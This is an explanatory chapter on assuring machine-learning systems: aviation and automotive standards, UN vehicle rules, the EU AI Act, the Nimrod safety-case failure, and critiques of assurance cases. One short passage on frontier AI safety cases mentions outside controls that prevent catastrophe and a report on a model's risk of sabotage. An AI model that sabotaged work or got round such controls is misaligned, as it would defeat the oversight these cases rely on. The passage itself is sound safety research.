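The older standards were designed for hand-written programs. If they fit learned components badly, the obvious remedy is a new standard with objectives for collecting data and training models. Auditors would still check that developers had followed a process, and nobody would have to judge an argument. Aviation is attempting this, while the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations has chosen to require both an audited process and a safety case.

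### A process standard for machine learning

In 2019, EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee to write a development standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer hope American and European regulators will both accept it, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to follow whatever the regulators adopt.

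The standard has not been published yet. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it that December. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a later target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, so the contents may still change. The title has already changed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "Process Standard", while the current title refers to "development and assurance considerations".

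Engineers often draw a conventional lifecycle as a V. They work down one arm from the requirements to the code, then up the other, testing small parts first and the whole system last. The draft adds a second V for learning, which turns the drawing into a W. The new steps apply to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need:

1. Engineers write requirements for the constituent and lay out its architecture.
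2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They build, train and tune the model.
4. They check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data and the trained model meet them.
5. They turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft under the existing standards, and check that it still performs as it did after training.

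The last step closes a gap left by DO-178C. A team following that standard can show that its code matches a written description of the model, but not that the model works as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machines that trained it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say engineers can assess this only after putting the model into the wider system or software.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. Developers must first assess how bad a failure would be, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment results in level A or B. An aircraft's equivalent of an automatic braking system could therefore be excluded as too critical, even if its model was trained in this way. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, in a second issue. It has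 also left out security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

### Learning assurance

The joint committee and EASA share a central idea, which EASA's guidance calls learning assurance. It consists of the planned actions developers take to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements and perform well enough on new or slightly altered inputs.

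EASA's objectives require substantial technical work as well as record-keeping. Developers must set requirements for data quality, including label accuracy, and check that the data meet them. They must test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. If they convert the trained model for use on an aircraft, they must show that the conversion has not made it worse. They must also be able to explain the model's outputs to engineers and, in a different form, to pilots.

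One objective calls for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than it did on known ones. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Suppose a tester checks n independent examples that played no part in training. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives:

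ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.012. If a detector missed 0.2 per cent of the pedestrians in the test, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss at most about 1.4 per cent of new ones. The calculation in the discussion of testing gave a much tighter limit for the same 20 misses because it took into account how rare misses were. Like the earlier calculations, this one holds only if test conditions resemble those in operation.

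EASA's limits are similar to those in the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only components trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposal for binding rules in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The latest version of EASA's guidance, from June 2026, extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user may be absent.

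### The reasons behind the draft

The committee's slides list several ways the draft addresses safety, and some of these serve as warrants, although the slides don't use that word. Excluding levels A and B limits the harm an unexpected error could do. Banning learning in service keeps the model in the aircraft the same as the one engineers tested. Keeping the existing standards means that hazard assessment and ordinary software still get the usual scrutiny.

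Other items on the list are harder to accept as written. One equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. SMIRK met its overall limit despite its trouble with construction workers, so meeting a threshold is evidence of safety only if the threshold is well chosen. Another item says that a deployed model, like any software, is either correct or incorrect. A learned classifier can be "correct" only in the sense of staying within an allowed error rate, and the developer still has to explain why that rate is low enough.

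The slides do not link any of these reasons to individual objectives. A developer who wanted to replace one data check with another would have no stated purpose to compare the two against. Users of DO-178C have the same problem. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for ED-324 in June 2027, and the committee could use it to record the reason for each objective while its members still remember.

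According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft emphasises the development process at the expense of evaluating the deployed model. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

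The FAA has tried approving one such component under its existing rules. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the software was at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results. The two sides then agreed on how this new kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements for this one function, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved paper.

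A published ED-324 would improve on applying DO-178C alone, because it would require evidence about the data and the deployed model as well as records of the development work. But it would not help with the systems that most need assurance, those at levels A and B, because the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American research report published in June 2026, also describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence. The FAA's study of a learned runway alignment system at level A, which used the overarching properties, is some evidence that engineers can construct an explicit argument for such a system, but very little evidence that a certifier would accept one.

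### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union's members. Their authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada.

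Both apply to systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, even if a person must take over when prompted. They do not apply to driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles among the categories in Regulation No. 185.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

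The process requirement is a safety management system, meaning the organisation, procedures and responsibilities a manufacturer uses to control risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it must cover the full life of the driving system and is subject to audit. Uber's automated driving group would presumably have failed such an audit at the time of the Tempe crash, because it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

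The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. Lawyers at Covington, in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe its contents in the drafts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Together, these must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The technical requirements determine much of what the case has to cover:

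- The system must avoid collisions with anything relevant to safety and obey traffic law.
- It must have a safe fallback when it can't continue, and manage the handover between automated and manual driving.
- It must include safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as well as provisions for cybersecurity and software updates.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to UN News, the manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. This requirement is valuable because it makes the manufacturer justify treating the test results as evidence, which a test score alone does not do. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

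Under Regulation No. 185, a national type approval authority reviews the case. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may do it, depending on how the country organises its approvals. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). People in many countries may therefore depend on how well one authority reviews the case.

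After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system's performance in service and report significant safety events to the authorities, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. These reports could reveal defeaters that nobody thought of during the review, such as a kind of pedestrian the detector often misses.

A rule based on a safety case still needs some lists and definitions. In May 2026, the experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users. An annex to the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until July.

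### When the UN rules take effect

Reports of the vote gave different dates for the rules. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, who expected them in January 2027. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), the suppliers' association CLEPA expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027.

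According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 28 July 2026. The forum's vote in June did not by itself put the regulation into force, because countries have six months from the notification to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be about 28 January 2027, as Guichard estimated.

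The GTR, by contrast, does not bind any manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that the forum's vote formally establishes a GTR, so GTR No. 26 has existed since 24 June 2026. Each country is expected to start the process of adopting it, and to explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. China has described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

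The first reviewers may have to work without agreed guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), the forum will discuss a guidance document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. By then, Regulation No. 185 should have been in force for more than a month. Even the finished guidance may leave reviewers a lot of freedom. A proposed introduction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that the guidance's examples are not compulsory and that each safety case must fit the particular system and be judged on its own merits.

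The rules' process requirements are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments that the European Commission proposed on 2 October 2026, which would harmonise audits of safety management systems and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

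### Two standards for road vehicles

Manufacturers preparing a safety case can use voluntary standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. Both involve an explicit argument, but they approach it differently.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside a road vehicle, and combines additions to the ISO 26262 process with principles for an assurance argument. UL 4600, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes it as establishing a safety case for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes behind it. UL 4600 also includes guidance on testing, software tools and safety culture. It does not prescribe one development process, so developers have to argue that their process was good enough.

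For example, SMIRK often missed construction workers. A carmaker using ISO/PAS 8800 would probably find this problem by checking whether the training pictures represent people in work clothes. One using UL 4600 might start from a claim that the vehicle avoids people near roadworks. Its evidence could include the detector's test results, a lower speed near roadworks or an arrangement that keeps the vehicle out of them.

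The two standards are compatible, because the component's argument can support a branch of the vehicle's case. But neither standard guarantees that the branches are consistent, so someone has to check for mismatches, such as a detector's case that assumes daylight when the vehicle's case includes driving at night.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies more on process. Providers of high-risk systems must have a documented quality management system that covers design, testing, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also meet requirements for the system itself, including appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

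Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it has met the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including safety components in electricity and water supply, the provider does this itself. It compares its quality system and technical documentation with those requirements, then signs a declaration. Some other systems need assessment by an outside body. If a provider follows the harmonised European standards, authorities presume that it has met the requirements those standards cover.

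The technical documentation contains parts of an argument. The provider must give reasons for the main design choices, record the assumptions behind them, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. But the Act does not require an overall case that connects these parts to a claim that the system is safe in its intended setting. Suppose a learned component controls the pressure in a water network. The provider could explain why the designers chose a certain neural network and why they measured its average error, but would not have to argue that a small average error prevents burst pipes.

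*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The AI Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles mainly to the rules for those sectors, which is one reason EASA is writing its own rules.

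| Rule or standard | Status in October 2026 | Does it require a process? | Does it require an explicit argument? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due in December 2026 | Yes, with objectives graded by level | Not in the committee's 2025 outline |
| EASA's learning assurance guidance | In use for early applications; binding rules proposed | Yes, along with evidence of performance | No overall case |
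| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to enter into force in late January 2027 | Yes, an audited safety management system | Yes |
| UN GTR No. 26 | Established in June 2026; binding only through national law | Yes, the same | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Published in 2020; voluntary | No fixed one, but the case must cover the processes used | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, a quality management system | No overall case, but reasons for some choices |

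### Frontier AI developers

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models are still mostly proposals. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the first kind in more detail for cyber attacks. Both papers show how a developer could argue that a model is safe, without making the case for a particular model in use.

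OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. This is a position on what the rules should be, not evidence that any training run is safe. Such a case would also be unusual because the finished model would not exist yet, so the developer would have to rely on earlier models, partly trained versions and the controls around the training run.

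At least one document close to a safety case has had an outside review. In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but not with all of its argument and evidence. The review was voluntary, and Anthropic did not need METR's approval to deploy the model, whereas an aircraft maker needs the certifier's approval before a new type can enter airline service.

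### Predictability, cost and fit

A great advantage of a process standard is that a firm can read it before spending any money. It can then count the objectives, estimate the work and ask its suppliers for the right records. A firm writing a safety case may not find out until the review that the authority wants two more years of road testing. This uncertainty probably hurts small firms most, because they have less experience with regulators and less money to survive a delay.

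This advantage depends on the standard being finished and applying to the product. ED-324 has had three planned publication dates, and a firm with a learned component at level A could not use it even if it were published tomorrow. The Collins network shows that a regulator and a firm can agree on evidence for a single function in the meantime, but a competitor might have to repeat much of the negotiation.

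Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if American and European regulators do not agree on a common process, firms will have to certify the same component twice, and the expense may keep useful safety technology out of aircraft. This is a good reason for regulators to agree with one another, but a weaker reason to agree on a process standard in particular, because under the 1958 agreement countries will recognise one another's approvals of automated vehicles even though each approval depends on a safety case.

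The objection about equal treatment is harder for supporters of safety cases to answer. Two manufacturers with the same evidence should get the same decision, and a list of objectives makes this more likely. With a case, the result also depends on how well the manufacturer writes and how closely the reviewer reads. A manufacturer might choose the authority it expects to be least demanding, knowing that other countries will recognise the approval. The UN guidance may reduce these differences, but detailed guidance would bring back some of the rigidity the forum was trying to avoid. Templates such as the AMLAS patterns are a reasonable compromise, because every developer has to answer the same questions but can give its own answers.

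The main reason for requiring an argument is that the technology changes faster than committees can list requirements for it. A car that takes spoken instructions can fail in ways that the drafters of a braking standard never considered, and a claim that the car is safe covers those failures even when the list does not. CLEPA says that the UN framework's technology neutrality lets suppliers support different designs rather than a single technical solution. Suppliers have an interest in flexible rules, but American vehicle administrators, who have to deal with the resulting vehicles, also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in a comment from AAMVA (2026).

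Flexibility also has a drawback, because a manufacturer can use an argument to avoid an inconvenient check. It might claim that its simulator is so good that it needs only a few hours of testing on real roads. A fixed minimum amount of road testing would prevent this, even for a manufacturer whose simulator really was that good. The UN rules allow the argument, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible, and the authority can reject the case. The protection this gives depends on whether the authority has people who know enough about simulators to disagree.

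## Do assurance cases do what is claimed for them?

An authority can also accept a safety case that is badly wrong. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The organisations responsible for the aircraft had finished the safety case the year before.

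### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the probable cause as fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

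Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, was the independent adviser. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

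The engineers had therefore listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because the aircraft had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time and the RAF had been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, part of the same hot-air system burst on another Nimrod.

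Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This judgement is counterfactual but plausible, since H73 was already on the list. A simple checklist might also have prevented the loss. A rule against signing off a case with open hazards would have stopped the handover, if anyone had enforced it. The ministry's team also failed to follow its own safety management plan. The Nimrod shows that an explicit case can become mere paperwork, just as a compliance file can, and that a careless process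 can undermine the case built on it.

### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. The cases covered trivial hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones, and they assessed old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring wear. Auditors checked how a case had been produced rather than what it contained. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

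Despite this, Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases. He wanted a single concise case for each type of aircraft, written in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted it called a "risk case", to remind the people writing it that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued that December, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

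The new name did not last. Britain's manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls them air system safety cases, but otherwise follows the review closely. The owner of a case must define the aircraft and how and where crews will use it, and must report on the case every year. The overall argument rests on management of the hazards, compliance with safety regulations, and confidence in the processes that produced the evidence.

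Other regulators have taken note. A guide for inspectors from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found. But knowing about the problem has not always solved it. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

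### Bias, inconsistency and bad reasoning

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to read ambiguous evidence as support. The Nimrod safety case closely fits this description. Leveson would rather engineers set out to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

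In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts that Leveson gives useful reminders of the limits of safety cases, but says she does not show that they don't work. He thinks she gives too much space to the Nimrod, and he cites published North Sea data against her. If he means the fall in reportable accidents after Piper Alpha, that is weak evidence. He also leaves the point about bias largely unanswered.

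A better answer is that the bias comes from wanting approval, and a developer who compiles a compliance file wants approval too. A written argument at least gives a sceptic specific claims to challenge. But this helps only if someone does challenge them, and nobody effectively challenged the Nimrod safety case.

Alan Wassyng, Tom Maibaum and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada raised a different objection, also in 2011. They argued that two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions, because nobody has defined in advance what counts as good enough. In more established branches of engineering, the designer of a product usually knows which tests it has to pass. The McMaster group wanted acceptance criteria for each kind of product, so that decisions would be repeatable.

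The Hazards Forum describes the same problem in practice, saying that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation at different times. It gives no figures, and it speaks for an industry that has to deal with the inspectors, but the complaint is believable. Templates such as the AMLAS patterns solve only part of the problem, because they don't set how convincing an answer has to be. For example, SMIRK's developers could fill in the whole template but would still have to choose the 93 per cent limit themselves.

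A process standard reduces this kind of disagreement, but two assessors applying DO-178C can still disagree about whether the requirements are "accurate". Assessors can also make consistently wrong decisions if the standard's list of objectives omits something important.

The reasoning in an assurance case may also be bad. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease examined three published safety arguments and found fallacies in them. One common fallacy is the argument from ignorance, in which an author treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The four used their findings to build a classification of fallacies that reviewers could check for.

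Three cases are far too few to show how common fallacies are. A fallacious argument can also have a true conclusion, so the result does not show that any of the systems was dangerous. Defenders of assurance cases can even cite this result in their favour, because reviewers can only find a fallacy in an argument that somebody has written down. The inference from a compliance file to safety may contain the same mistakes, but nobody has written it out for reviewers to check. However, the three arguments were published with fallacies in them, so writing an argument down isn't enough to remove its fallacies.

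### Evidence that assurance cases help

Leveson also complained that most papers about safety cases explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion, and that few examined whether safety cases worked. Six years later, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill published a study for NASA of what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". Over a year, they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They sorted their findings into seven claimed benefits, and for each they described how it was supposed to come about, the evidence for and against it, and the caveats.

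This was useful because "assurance cases work" can mean several things. A case might help engineers find hazards while they design the system, help a regulator reach the right decision, or help a later team understand what a change would affect. Evidence that cases provide one of these benefits is not evidence that they provide the others. But a literature survey and a dozen interviews cannot measure whether cases provide any of them. People who use a method professionally are likely to think well of it, and they have seldom built the same system both with and without a case.

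Supporters of the method concede that this evidence is still missing. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins propose research to fill the gap. Researchers would first establish the needs a safety case is supposed to meet, then set out the steps by which writing one might meet them, and only then choose how to measure whether it does. Habli and Hawkins have long argued for explicit safety arguments and took part in the wheel-braking comparison, so their admission carries some weight.

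One of the more detailed studies, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), examined the first documented attempt to use safety cases in healthcare. It drew on 143 interviews and 13 safety cases written by clinical teams. Writing the cases helped the teams notice hazards they had previously missed. It also required skills and time that were in short supply, and frontline staff lacked the power to fix some of the hazards they found.

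The study supports the claim that writing an assurance case can reveal hazards, at least among people with little experience of formal hazard analysis. It does not show whether the teams needed the argument to find those hazards, because they might have found the same ones through hazard analysis alone. The study also had no comparable teams that used another method, so it cannot show that patients became safer.

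The most important missing evidence is about whether a written argument helps reviewers find flaws. The examples of SMIRK's construction worker and the brake controller's fourth mode make it seem plausible that writing a warrant down helps a reviewer notice when it is bad, but they are only illustrations. No study cited here has given two groups of reviewers the same evidence, given only one group the argument, and counted how many planted flaws each group found.

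None of this favours process standards, because researchers have not tested them in controlled studies either. Civil aviation's safety record is stronger evidence than supporters of assurance cases can offer for most industries, but it comes from aircraft that run conventional software.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how convincing a case is, which might help when reviewers disagree. An assessor usually scores how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, and a formula combines these scores into a single score for the top-level claim.

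In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the published techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. The people who proposed these techniques had rarely tested them with controlled experiments or historical studies. They usually gave a single example in which the calculation produced a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for counterexamples and found that the techniques could produce implausible results.

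The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose an aircraft has 100 known hazards, and the top claim is that all of them are under control. The assessor has 99 per cent confidence that this is true of 99 hazards. For the last one, a fire that would destroy the aircraft, there is no evidence at all, so the assessor gives it zero. A technique that averages the numbers gives:

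(99 × 0.99 + 0) / 100 ≈ 0.98

If the regulator requires 0.95, the aircraft passes. The uncontrolled fire lowers the figure by only one percentage point, even though the fire alone leaves the top claim unsupported. An engineer could raise the figure to 0.99 by deleting the fire from the list.

Multiplying the numbers solves this problem, since one zero makes the product zero. But suppose the engineers fix the fire hazard, so that all 100 hazards have a confidence of 0.99. If we treat the hazards as independent, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A less careful team that identified only 50 of the 100 hazards would get 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The careful team's aircraft looks worse because the team found more hazards.

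The assessor could add a separate number for confidence that the list is complete. Whether the list is complete is the right question, but no formula can answer it. The number would be somebody's judgement about hazards that nobody has thought of, and it could easily dominate the result. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before being used to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

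That conclusion seems right. It also matters for the conservative Bayesian methods, because if an assessor takes the prior from a confidence figure calculated in one of these ways, the figure's weaknesses also weaken the claim about the failure rate.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to these problems by making the reasoning stricter. In *Assurance 2.0*, they ask authors to make each step deductive wherever they can, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. An argument that an aircraft is safe because its engineers have controlled every listed hazard is not deductive, because the list may be incomplete. The author has to add a claim that no other hazards matter and support it with evidence. If that isn't possible, the author must acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

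They also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares P(e | c), the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, with P(e | ¬c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. One example is the belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of 30 years without a catastrophic fire was 99 per cent with a safe duct and 70 per cent with an unsafe one, the measure is 0.29/1.69, or about 0.17. A test that a safe design would pass 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time scores 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend using numbers here. They think it is enough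 to ask the question and answer it with "low", "medium" or "high".

The search for defeaters is the part of their proposal that deals most directly with confirmation bias. Authors would look for defeaters systematically and record each one with the reason for dismissing it or the change they made in response. They might also write a countercase, an assurance case for the claim that the system is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson wanted.

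A countercase for the Nimrod could easily have started from facts known before the accident. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, the duct was hot enough to ignite it, the bay had no fire suppression, and part of the hot-air system had recently burst on another aircraft. But it is much easier to choose these facts afterwards. A team working in 2004 would have had to consider many other hazards in the same way, without knowing which one would matter.

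Stricter reasoning takes more work. Deductive steps often need extra evidence, and a countercase may need almost as much work as the original. Even a deductive argument can have a false premise. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to decide consciously about every remaining doubt, but the ministry's team did make a decision about H73, and it was wrong. Their paper is a manifesto based on logic and on experience with existing methods, and it does not report a trial of whether reviewers make better decisions using their approach.

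A search for defeaters is also hard to check from outside, because a short list could mean that the case is strong or that nobody looked hard. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (*Defeater Cards*, 2026) surveyed 46 papers and concluded that developers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasons for dismissing them. They propose a standard card for each defeater that would state who raised it and how, which part of the system and which conditions it applies to, how serious it is, what the developers did about it, and what risk remains. The card would also preserve the discussion, since a rejected objection may become relevant when the system changes.

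Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater for this claim is that the wind may be much more turbulent higher up. If the developers dismiss the defeater because the drone will only fly low, they note on the card that the question must be reopened before anyone raises the height limit. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems to show that the format was usable, but left user studies for later. The danger is that the cards become routine paperwork, and a team could fill in many of them about minor matters while missing its own equivalent of H73.

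### Independent challenge

Someone other than the author should therefore try to defeat the case. Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation, wrote in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends that a safety case needs people skilled at writing it and others skilled at criticising its assumptions, and that the critics are too often missing. Kelly also warned that large coloured diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident.

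QinetiQ was nominally the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but it did not clarify its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. A certifier who saw only QinetiQ's signature would have believed that an independent review had taken place. A signed code review in a process file has the same weakness, and making the argument explicit does not fix it.

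The British military manual tries to protect reviewers from commercial pressure and from pressure by colleagues and people of higher rank. It lets the owner of a safety case choose who reviews it, and suggests that the reviewer could come from another branch of the armed forces. This is sensible, but Haddon-Cave wanted cases written in-house because outside consultants knew too little about the aircraft, and outside reviewers may have the same problem. A reviewer who knows the aircraft well, however, may share the assumption that it is safe anyway.

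For a learned component, the reviewer needs to understand hazards, data and statistics, and needs enough time to examine the evidence itself. Few people have all of these skills, so an organisation would usually need a small team. Such a review is probably the most expensive of the repairs, but it is hard to do without because stricter arguments and better records of defeaters both depend on someone reading them critically.

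### Language models as authors and reviewers

A language model can read a long document in minutes, so it is an attractive substitute for scarce reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases. The models judged whether each argument was understandable, followed the rules of the notation, was complete enough to assess, and stood up to criticism. The researchers tested each combination of model, case and criterion with three styles of instruction, five times each, for a total of 960 reviews.

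The models could find real gaps. In the case for a painkiller pump, one goal was that the developers had mitigated the risk of an overdose, but the published argument included no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Better instructions made the models' responses much more informative. On a scale from 1 (totally informative) to 5 (uninformative), the models averaged between about 3.0 and 3.5 with a simple request, and between about 1.2 and 1.5 with step-by-step guidance and a worked example.

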